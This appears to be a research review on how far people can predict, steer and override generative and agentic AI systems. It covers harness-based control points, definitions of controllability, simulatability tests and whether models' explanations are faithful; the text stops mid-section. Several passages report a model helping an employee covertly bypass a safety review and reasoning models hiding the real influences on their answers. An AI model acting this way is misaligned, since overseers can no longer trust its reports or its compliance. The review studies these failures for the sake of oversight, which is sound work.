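# Controllability of generative and agentic AI systems: predicting, steering and overriding what a model does

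## What it means to control a system that generates or acts

An AI system is controllable if a person, or another agent outside the system, can intervene in how it works. The term comes from engineering. Manheim and Homewood (2025) note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that early control theory made controllability depend on a known system and sufficient feedback. An air conditioner meets both requirements because it measures the room temperature and its designers know how cooling affects it. Systems that write text, make images or carry out tasks on a computer meet them less well. Their developers cannot list in advance everything the systems may produce, and users often see only the result.

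A generative system, such as a chatbot, produces text, images, code or other content in response to an input. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it choose and carry out several steps with tools such as a browser, a file system or a mail account. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting such systems, distinguishes agents from chatbots by this direct access to tools, which lets an agent take actions that a chatbot can only describe. Agents vary in autonomy. Some only propose actions for a person to approve, others handle well-defined subtasks and hand control back when something unexpected happens, and a few run continuously with a human override as the only control over them.

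### The model and the harness

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's mail and calendar, and the user asks it to clear the inbox and move Thursday's meeting with the supplier to next week. A chatbot could suggest which messages look unimportant and draft a note to the supplier, but the user would have to do the rest. An agent carries out the whole task itself, in a loop. Software sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search for unread mail. The software runs the search, adds the results to the model's next input, and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the software ends the run. The sequence of actions (forty newsletters archived, three replies sent, one meeting moved) is called the agent's trajectory.

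*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a model as a learned function from a context to an output, and the harness as the external system that determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call, how results come back and when execution may stop. If the model in an email agent outputs a request to delete a message, the message stays in the mailbox until the harness executes the request. Someone can therefore block the deletion without changing the model.

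*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition of "harness" in the literature, only a recurring division of labour in which the model supplies the reasoning and the harness supplies the tools and constraints. The paper also reviews evidence that changing the harness changes what the same model can do. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes a stricter test with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model's obedience. A harness that has no delete tool or refuses every delete request meets the fourth condition, but one whose only control is an instruction never to delete anything does not.

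The fourth condition correctly distinguishes two kinds of safeguard, but it makes the definition of a harness too narrow for this report. It would exclude a simple loop that connects a model to a mailbox without any limits, even though someone ought to assess how controllable such a system is. The broader sense is more useful here. In that sense, a harness is the software around a model that connects it to tools, files and accounts and executes its actions, whether or not it contains any limits.

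### The ISO definition and its two conditions

The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in an AI system's functioning. To be controllable, the system must represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to control it. It must also accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. An activity list that shows which message the assistant is handling partly meets the first condition, and a pause command that the harness carries out meets the second. A person needs both to prevent an unwanted deletion, because they must know when to pause the assistant and be able to do so.

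The specification comes with a vocabulary, which maps onto the inbox as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | An authorised human or other outside agent that performs a control | The user, or a program that ends the run after 200 actions |
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a controller can apply control | The instruction box, the permission setting for outgoing mail, the pause button |
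| Span of control | The control points that serve one particular purpose | For holding back mail: the send permission and the pause button |
| Transfer of control | A change of controller, in which one releases control points and another takes them over | The user takes over the calendar and reschedules the meeting by hand |
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | The run has paused and a draft reply sits unsent |
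| Unsafe state | Any other state, including an uncertain one | The assistant is deleting messages and nobody can tell which |
| Out of control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions | The connection to the server has failed and the assistant there keeps deleting |

A transfer of control changes only who holds the control points, but its timing matters. If the user takes over after the assistant has cancelled Thursday's meeting but before it has sent the new invitation, the user inherits a half-moved meeting and may not know it. ISO/IEC warn of such uncertainty on both sides of a handover. Their vocabulary also includes a partial remedy, the atomic operation, which happens either completely or not at all. If the harness treated "cancel and reinvite" as one atomic operation, a handover could not leave the meeting half-moved.

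Safety is also different from success at a task. ISO/IEC give the example of a credit system that blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted the repayment risk, which is a failure at the task but not an unsafe state. Conversely, an assistant asked to empty an inbox can complete the task unsafely by archiving everything, including an unread letter from the tax office. A report that the task is complete is therefore poor evidence that anyone was in control of the system.

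The first condition is the harder one for a language model. ISO/IEC recommend that designers define states that are meaningful, last long enough to test, can be observed through logs or similar means, and can be entered through defined operations. A harness can have such states, such as waiting, running a tool or paused, but the content of the next message is harder to define this way. According to the specification, nobody can determine in advance the full range of outputs of a deep learning model, meaning a large neural network that learns from data, so there can always be states that no designer identified. A user can see from a status line that the assistant is sending a reply, but not that the reply apologizes to the supplier for something that never happened.

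For agents in particular, *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) offers a narrower definition. A system is controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it keeps its ordinary usefulness when no such signal is present. The second condition excludes systems that are easy to stop only because they do nothing. Among the requirements that Li and colleagues derive, persistence adds most to the ISO conditions. For example, a user might interrupt an assistant at the third step to say that mail from the bank must stay where it is. If the assistant confirms this but archives a letter from the bank at the sixtieth step, control has failed even though the system accepted the instruction. Li and colleagues also distinguish controllability from alignment, the training of models to follow human preferences and safety policies, because a system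 that behaves well on average may still not yield when somebody tells it to.

### Control as getting what one wants

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by what the person does. To be in control is to choose goals that are plausibly attainable but would not happen by themselves, and then to reach them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or a win in a fair lottery, which cannot be achieved reliably. The paper calls whoever sets the goals an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach them a system. In the inbox case, the user is the entity, and the system includes the assistant, the mail server and the user's own habits of reading mail.

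Being in control then has four requirements. The entity must be able to set its goals and change them, for example when the supplier turns out to be away all next week. It needs a working control loop that senses what is happening, decides and intervenes. It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole, so an assistant trying to empty the inbox must not do so at the expense of the meeting.

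Two consequences follow that do not follow from the ISO definition. People can control what they care about without directly controlling an AI system, and they can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a user who receives thousands of automated scheduling requests may miss an important message even though their AI assistant obeys every command. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to someone and to a level. A user can lose control over the wording of one reply while still controlling their schedule for the week.

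The drawback of such a broad definition is that it leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to the people who set the goal. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the assistant and still disagree about whether its user is in control. A tester has to fix a goal and a success rate before applying the definition to a particular product.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

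Another account of control grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. The phrase had entered United Nations talks by 2014, but it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a philosophical definition. They begin by arguing that a person's presence is not enough, because someone may be able to press a button yet lack the information, options or psychological capacity needed for meaningful control.

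Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Under that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include machines and derive two necessary conditions.

The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons and facts that are relevant in the circumstances. A correct result does not prove that it does, because the system must also behave differently when those reasons or facts are different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. Similarly, an assistant could archive forty newsletters correctly only because they all arrived before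 eight in the morning. It would then also archive a hospital's letter that arrived at half past seven.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the condition, although nobody intends any misuse. The condition also fails if the assistant's developers know that it confuses suppliers with similar names and rely on users to check, while the users assume that it never makes this mistake.

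*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classic control theory, which deals with the causal relation between controller and system. Tracking concerns how far the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals. The relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators rather than the user, so a car that will not let its user speed can still be under meaningful human control. Such control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who, in an unlawful attack, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law satisfies both conditions for meaningful human control and is culpable for that reason.

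Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a difficulty for tracking, which is that reasons, once weighed, do not always favour a single action. For example, Tuesday may suit the supplier and Wednesday a colleague, and nothing in the user's reasons decides between them. An assistant that silently picks Tuesday makes a choice that belonged to the user, and tracking provides no way to judge whether it did well.

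### Prevention, review and two awkward runs

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight by when each happens and at what level. Control happens before or during operation and uses technical and operational means to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid future ones. For example, a setting that blocks outgoing mail is control, while reviewing the sent folder is oversight, which prevents later failures only if someone changes a setting as a result.

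Whether a check counts as control or oversight depends on where the system's boundary lies. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line that ends with a human inspector who rejects faulty goods. The inspection is oversight of a process that has already failed if the line and the inspector are treated as two systems, but it is control if they are treated as one system that includes a person. Manheim and Homewood regard this choice as a management decision with practical effects. An outbox that holds each reply for ten minutes has the same ambiguity. The assistant has already made its mistake, but the supplier has not yet received it, which is what matters, at least to the supplier.

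The accounts disagree more sharply about a run that nobody can reach. Suppose that the user has worked with the assistant for months, knows its weaknesses, removes the delete tool, restricts outgoing mail to one supplier, starts the run and boards a ten-hour flight without internet. Everything goes as the user wished. If the user is the controller, both ISO conditions fail for those ten hours, because the user can neither observe the system's state nor send it instructions. ISO/IEC also count uncertain states as unsafe, which brings the run close to their definition of an out of control state. On the account of Chin and colleagues, the user was in control throughout, having set a goal and reached it by a method that reliably works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could agree, provided that the system tracks the right reasons and somebody truly understands it, because they reject the demand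 for an operator who decides at or near the moment of action. Manheim and Homewood would class the restrictions as control exercised in advance. If the harness contains a program that watches the run and can end it, the system is controllable under the ISO definition, though not by its user, because a controller need not be human.

If the user instead sits at the screen with a working pause button and approves eighty replies without reading any, both ISO conditions hold. The tracing condition probably fails, because the user has little grasp of the effects of the unread replies. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who only confirms what a machine has computed adds a veneer of oversight to an automated process. For Chin and colleagues, control depends on whether the replies reliably serve the user's goals, and with a good assistant they might.

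The ISO conditions are the most practical starting point because a tester can check them on a product without deciding whose reasons count. A system that meets them has the means of control. ISO/IEC accordingly describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Experiments are needed to show whether a person can use those means in time and with the intended effect.

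### What the user, the deploying organisation and the developer can each control

Each control point in an agent belongs to a particular person or organization. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment, and treats each as a possible point of oversight. Users of Claude choose which tools to enable and can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user can let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

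Users can also type a prohibition, but this gives them weaker control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others and can still violate. For example, an agent told "Do not write to anyone except the supplier" can still write to someone else unless the harness restricts its send permission to the supplier's address.

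The organisation that deploys the assistant decides which accounts, data and networks it can reach, and may add standing instructions or approval rules. The organisation's own procedures can also fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites the two-person sign-off at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which was a real safeguard, but the agent inherited the authority that was supposed to enforce it. An assistant that works under a manager's login can likewise acquire the manager's right to approve.

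The developer trains the model and, in a finished product, usually builds the harness, and so largely determines which control points everyone else has. That influence can end at release. Manheim and Homewood note that developers who publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, generally have no oversight of what others deploy, and that further training can bypass the built-in controls. Controls can also fail when a system is put to a new use, even if nothing technical changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of someone using a self-driving car to transport children when its safety case depends on a passenger who can take the wheel. Similarly, an assistant's requests for approval don't provide control if an organisation schedules it to run at three in the morning, when nobody is there to answer them.

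Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two duties from this dependence. Users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they may have to do, much as a pilot checks an aircraft, and designers should make that check feasible.

### The parts of control

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* treats limiting an action beforehand, stopping it while it is under way and reversing it afterwards as a single capacity. Arranging the two ISO conditions along this timeline gives six parts of control.

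Seeing the system's present state before it acts helps only if the controller can infer what comes next. Anticipating means predicting what the system will do and what effect it will have. A user who cannot anticipate has no basis for choosing one instruction over another. Steering means moving the system's behaviour towards what the user wants. A user can steer a generative system only to outputs in its reachable set, which contains every output that some sequence of user inputs can produce from a given starting point. For agents that write code, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes steering as an intervention u, applied by the user at a control point c, that changes the actions the agent is on course to perform from τ = (s₁, …, s_N) to a modified trajectory τ′. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) develops another approach, in which the user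 steers an agent by setting limits and agreeing a plan before it starts. Approving happens immediately before an action, when the harness holds the action until a controller permits it.

Once the agent is running, a controller can interrupt it, then let it resume, redirect it or take over. Stopping ends the run, and may take more than pressing a button if the agent still has working credentials for the mail account. Undoing restores what the agent changed. Manheim and Homewood would class most undoing as oversight, since it comes after the failure, but it is also an intervention in what the system has done, and a user who has just lost a folder of mail will look for it in the same place as the pause button. Overriding covers several of these parts of control. It means replacing, blocking, halting or reversing what a system has decided or done.

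The parts occur in this order, but designers cannot plan them in the same order. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that an operation can be undone only if it preserves what is needed to reverse it. The user can restore an archived message because archiving keeps it, and can move the meeting back to Thursday. But the supplier has already read the invitation, and only restricting the permission to send before the run began could have prevented that.

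## How well users can predict what a system will do

A user can block outgoing mail before a run only if they realize the assistant might send some. Anticipating an agent means predicting three separate things: its output, such as the wording of a reply to a supplier; its next action, such as whether it will open the calendar or write to the supplier first; and the effect of that action on the world. A user may correctly expect the assistant to move Thursday's meeting without knowing that this gives up the conference room.

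### Why outputs, actions and effects are hard to predict

The same request can produce different replies, partly because of random sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) estimated how far this limits prediction in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked two models yes/no questions many times and calculated how well an ideal observer would do by always predicting each model's most frequent answer. This observer would make 77.8% fewer mistakes than ordinary predictors for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% fewer for Gemma-3-27B. The remaining mistakes come from chance, and no knowledge of the model would remove them. Free-text replies leave more room for chance than yes/no answers.

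Small changes in wording can also have large effects, even when few users would think they change the task. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function that returns random numbers. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30, although the program computed the same thing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower a model's performance.

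An agent's next action depends on its whole context, which grows with every tool result. After several steps, the model may be responding to emails the user has never read. Some of the context may also be hidden from the user from the start. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review, and attribute this to a standing instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Someone who saw only the employee's request would have had little reason to expect that response.

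Experience with an assistant can also go out of date. A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name or buttons, and what a user learned about how the old model behaved may not hold for the new one.

Even a correctly predicted action can have an unexpected effect, because the effect depends on the state of the tools. Deleting a message may move it to a bin for thirty days on one account and erase it permanently on another. An address that looks like one person's may belong to a mailing list. A colleague may have edited the calendar since the assistant last read it. Knowing the model well does not help a user predict these effects, because they depend on facts outside the model.

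In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people trying an agent for the first time generally did not know what to expect when they sent a prompt, and they hesitated because the agent might do too much. The paper calls this "prompt gambling". Some thought they had to hand over one step at a time, while others wrote very detailed prompts to keep the agent from doing the wrong thing. Participants also misunderstood when and why they had to take over. The groups were small, with 9 to 13 people per comparison, and practice might remove some of the confusion.

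### Measuring prediction with simulatability tests

Researchers use simulatability tests to measure how well people can predict a model's answers. A person sees how a model answered one question, often with the model's explanation, and predicts how it will answer a related question. The tester then asks the model the related question and compares its answer with the prediction. Participants must predict the model's answer even if they think that answer is false.

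Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, worked out a version for explanations in ordinary language. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in a Muslim-majority country do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that the model also thinks pork belly is hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it is not. To test such inferences systematically, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each explanation. People then judged which answer the explanation implied, if any. The score, called simulation precision, is

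precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)],

where C* is the set of related questions for which people could infer an answer, h(x′) is the answer they inferred for question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The term in square brackets counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On yes/no questions that required several facts, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where random guessing would give about 50%. People also rated how plausible the explanations were, and the ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). A user therefore cannot pick out the more predictive explanations by how convincing they sound.

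Precision alone does not show how much the explanation contributed, because people might have guessed many of the answers without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a two-phase procedure that separates the two. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the related question, and makes a prediction. The predictor then receives the explanation as well and predicts again. Mayne and colleagues turn the difference into a normalised gain:

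gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%, because the explanation has removed a third of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease, and the predictor had to predict how the model would judge a patient who differed in one or two features. The models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, but about 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In a dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight ahead and let four men die instead of four women, citing a principle of taking no active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to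 swerve.

The predictors in that experiment were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) instead asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth caution that the sample was small, so the two-point gain in accuracy may be noise. The rise in confidence is more worrying for control, because users who feel much surer of their predictions but are hardly more accurate will check less.

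Participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also decided the follow-up question, but could mislead when they included a persuasive but irrelevant detail. An explanation can therefore improve prediction in some cases without faithfully describing how the model reached its answer.

Language models gained far more from the same kind of help. The weaker of Hong and Roth's two automated judges improved by about 30 percentage points on average, and the stronger by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the automated judge matched their predictions only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found closer agreement between GPT-4 and people, but their participants judged what an explanation logically implied, a narrower task than guessing what a model will do. Although the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured are good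 evidence that explanations contain useful information, they only weakly support the claim that people can use it.

A further weakness of automated tests is that a predictor can score well without any explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how another model would classify texts, such as which profession a biography described. Given only the task and the category names, with no explanations or examples, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets. The other model had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true category would have scored 50%. The predictors evidently shared many of its mistakes, and adding explanations changed few of their predictions. When Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with neutral labels, an "explanation" that merely revealed the name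 beat all the genuine explanations of its type. People can take a similar shortcut by working out the right answer and assuming that the system will give it, but this fails when the system makes a mistake, which is when the prediction matters most.

Most of these tests use questions with only a few possible answers. For longer outputs, such as a letter, users may be able to predict some of the content but not the exact wording. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate points and had people check how many held for its outputs on related inputs. The share was 81% to 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. A rule such as "include the key event" applies from one article to the next, whereas medical advice depends on the details of each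 patient. The annotators could see the outputs, so these figures measure how reliable the explanations were, not how well people would have predicted the outputs unaided.

Looking inside a model has not yet solved the problem of predicting its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. They gave it three kinds of tool that translate the other model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the feature that the change concerned and the behaviour in question, but almost never the causal link between them.

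### From one success to the next task

In everyday use, people mostly decide what to trust an assistant with by generalising from what they have seen it do well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations across 79 tasks. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. Their revisions followed regular patterns and were more likely after a wrong answer than after a right one.

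A model that answers one question correctly does not always answer similar ones correctly. Llama-2-70B, for instance, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after several exchanges, then failed on an almost identical question. Vafa and colleagues show why this can make a more capable model worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user knows this and uses it only for arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. If its user concludes that it can do all mathematics and relies on it accordingly, it will make more mistakes than the first model, even though it can answer every question the first can.

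Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs about eight models matched the models' answers. A correct answer scored b, the estimated probability that the model would be right, and a wrong answer scored α(1 − b). A user relies on the model only when b reaches α / (1 + α), so a larger α describes a more cautious user. GPT-4 had the best score at a threshold of 50% (α = 1) and the worst at 99%. The exact ranking deserves little weight, because the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the beliefs came from a small language model trained on the survey answers. Still, the comparison shows that a more capable model's abilities are not necessarily easier to predict.

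Other research suggests why people misjudge what a system can do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for a language model. Both assumptions work reasonably well for a human assistant, since someone who can negotiate a contract can usually read a calendar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats the unevenness of a model's abilities as an economic problem, in which the model's usefulness depends on both its average quality and whether users can discover where it is reliable.

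Teaching can help users predict a language model's errors. An earlier attempt to teach people a model's typical failures did not make them more accurate when they answered questions with its help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone who rightly distrusts the model may still not know the answer. When they instead measured whether people could anticipate the model's errors, teaching had a positive effect.

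Teaching users which types of problem a model often gets wrong can warn them of only some of its errors. Stringham and colleagues searched a set of school mathematics problems for types that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a more capable model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so even a user who always recognized that type would have had no warning of nearly 90% of GPT-4o's errors.

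### How errors compound over a long task

The user of an agent has to predict a whole sequence of steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the user has a 95% chance of predicting each one correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance of predicting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of having predicted every step so far falls below one half at the fourteenth step. To have a 95% chance of predicting all 20, the user would need about a 99.7% chance of predicting each one.

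Independence is a simplification, and the share of whole trajectories that users predict correctly can be higher or lower than it implies. A user who completely misreads 5% of tasks and fully understands the rest is right about 95% of steps and also predicts 95% of whole trajectories. Errors can also cause further errors. A user who does not foresee the supplier's automatic reply at the third step makes all later predictions for a situation that no longer exists. The 36% figure holds without independence if 0.95 is the probability of predicting each step correctly given that all earlier predictions were right.

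Users often don't need to predict the steps an agent will take, such as the order in which it will archive forty newsletters. Predicting the outcome is enough if every route the agent might take is acceptable, which usually means that the steps are harmless or easy to reverse. It is not enough if the agent moves a meeting to Tuesday by forwarding a supplier a whole email thread that includes internal notes on prices. A user who checked only the calendar would see the expected change and miss the disclosure.

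A user can therefore concentrate on steps that send, delete, pay or disclose something. If only two of the 20 steps do so, the same arithmetic gives 0.95², or about 90%. This holds only if the other 18 are harmless and the agent takes no consequential step the user failed to consider.

### Previews, dry runs and warnings

A user can sometimes observe what a system does instead of predicting it. A product can let its users run a changed prompt and see the result. Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictor do this, because it could then have obtained the answer directly.

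A preview shows an action before the harness executes it, such as a finished reply and its recipient. If the harness stores the reply and sends it unchanged, random sampling can no longer change it. If the model instead writes the reply again after the user has seen the preview, the version it sends may differ. An agent's written plan is a rougher preview of many steps, and the agent can depart from it.

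A dry run goes through the whole task without making lasting changes. Tools that only read, such as a mail search, work normally, while tools that send, move or delete record what they would have done. The user receives a list of these actions, such as forty messages to archive and one invitation to send. The list can be wrong about later steps, because the recipient can't answer an unsent invitation and the agent has to continue without a reply or with an invented one. New mail may also arrive before the real run. The harness can replay the recorded actions exactly, which removes the randomness but also prevents the agent from adapting to anything new.

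If the agent instead starts afresh, a clean dry run is limited evidence, because dry runs tend to reveal frequent faults but often miss rare ones. Gemma's explanations misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, so a single trial would reveal that fault about 87% of the time. If a fault occurs in one run in twenty, a single trial would miss it 95% of the time, and 20 independent trials would still miss it about 36% of the time.

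Previews leave users most unsure of what an action will change, and warnings about consequences address this uncertainty. A warning such as "This invitation will go to 14 people, and you cannot recall it" gives the user information that the text of the invitation may not show. The harness can produce such a warning by checking the address list and the mail server's rules, and the warning is then as reliable as those checks. If the model writes the warning itself, the warning is another prediction, which may sound plausible and be wrong. Training might make such predictions more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the measured effects of changes to their prompts, and the models became better at predicting their own behaviour in new cases. However, those predictions concerned what the models would write, and a warning about a mailbox also requires knowledge of the mailbox.

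The experiments on explanations and teaching cannot show how much previews, dry runs and warnings help users, so this needs to be measured separately. The two-phase procedure would work well here. Users would first predict which messages an assistant will move, who will receive mail and what will change in the calendar. They would then see a preview or a warning and predict again before the real run. The test should score predictions of actions and effects separately and record users' confidence, because a preview could make users more confident without making them more accurate, as Hong and Roth found with explanations.

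## Why an explanation does not give power to steer

Users who cannot predict what an assistant will do often ask it for its reasons. Good reasons may help them predict its next answer, as simulatability tests suggest, but do not necessarily let them change it. Some people know exactly why a system decided against them and still cannot change the decision. Steering does not require an explanation either, since people redirect systems every day that nobody can explain.

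Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) quotes the rule, under which it is not enough to say that the applicant missed a qualifying score. Suppose the lender truthfully cites a credit history of only eleven months. The applicant understands the reason but can only wait for the history to lengthen. By contrast, a user who asks a chatbot for a friendlier letter usually gets one, although neither the user nor the developer could trace how the request changed the wording.

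| | Can steer the result | Cannot steer the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a true explanation** | A user reads a mail rule that files every message containing "unsubscribe", and edits it | A loan applicant learns that her credit history is too short |
| **Has no explanation** | A user asks a chatbot for a friendlier letter and gets one | A supplier's messages vanish into the archive of a customer's assistant, and the supplier never learns why |

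Each cell describes a person's relation to a system, so the same system can belong in several cells. The lender can change the minimum credit history that the applicant cannot meet, and the customer can tell the assistant to leave the supplier's mail alone.

An explanation gives someone control only if it is true of the system, the person understands it, it identifies something that can change, and the person has access to that thing. The mail rule meets all four conditions because the text that explains the filter is also the text that runs it. Explanations of language models can fail any of these conditions.

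### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Suppose the assistant that archives everything arriving before eight in the morning says it archived the hospital's letter because it did not recognize the sender. The user adds the hospital to the address book, but the assistant still archives the hospital's next letter that arrives before eight.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanations of its own output are never reports of what happened inside it. A request for an explanation starts another run of the same model, which again predicts likely text. That run cannot inspect the training data, parameters or internal activity behind the first answer, so it has no basis for describing them. Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief with invented court cases. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered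 that they were.

This argument is strongest for explanations that a model writes after its answer. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long working text first, are a harder case because they generate their answers from that text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the working text to test whether it affects the answer. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, on which Albert Einstein almost always appears. Then they inserted a line that read as if the model had decided to leave Einstein out because it hated humans. Across 50 such requests, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of lists before the insertion. Afterwards, it appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8% of those from two Qwen models.

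The inserted text therefore steered the answers. But when Hao and colleagues asked why the name was missing, the models rarely gave the inserted reason. DeepSeek-R1 gave it in 5.1% of cases, and the Qwen models in 1.0% and 17.9%. One typical reply was that the list favoured a diversity of fields. With a milder inserted reason, the larger Qwen model gave it about 71% of the time and the smaller one only 14%. These rates are lower bounds, because Hao and colleagues counted a reply only if the model presented the reason as its own. In a case study where the same line was in the user's prompt, the model attributed the omission to the user. That is reassuring for ordinary steering, where the cause is usually an instruction the user typed.

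Working text can also leave out what influenced an answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its working text mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used this method in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so the low 2025 figures are not a fixed property of reasoning models and may not hold for current ones.

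Acknowledgement also varied with the type of hint, and was lowest, at 35.5% of cases, for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planted hints are also an artificial test, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without them, though generally less in reasoning models than in others.

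It also matters which text a user can read. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 responses in which a model chose the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched the working text and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

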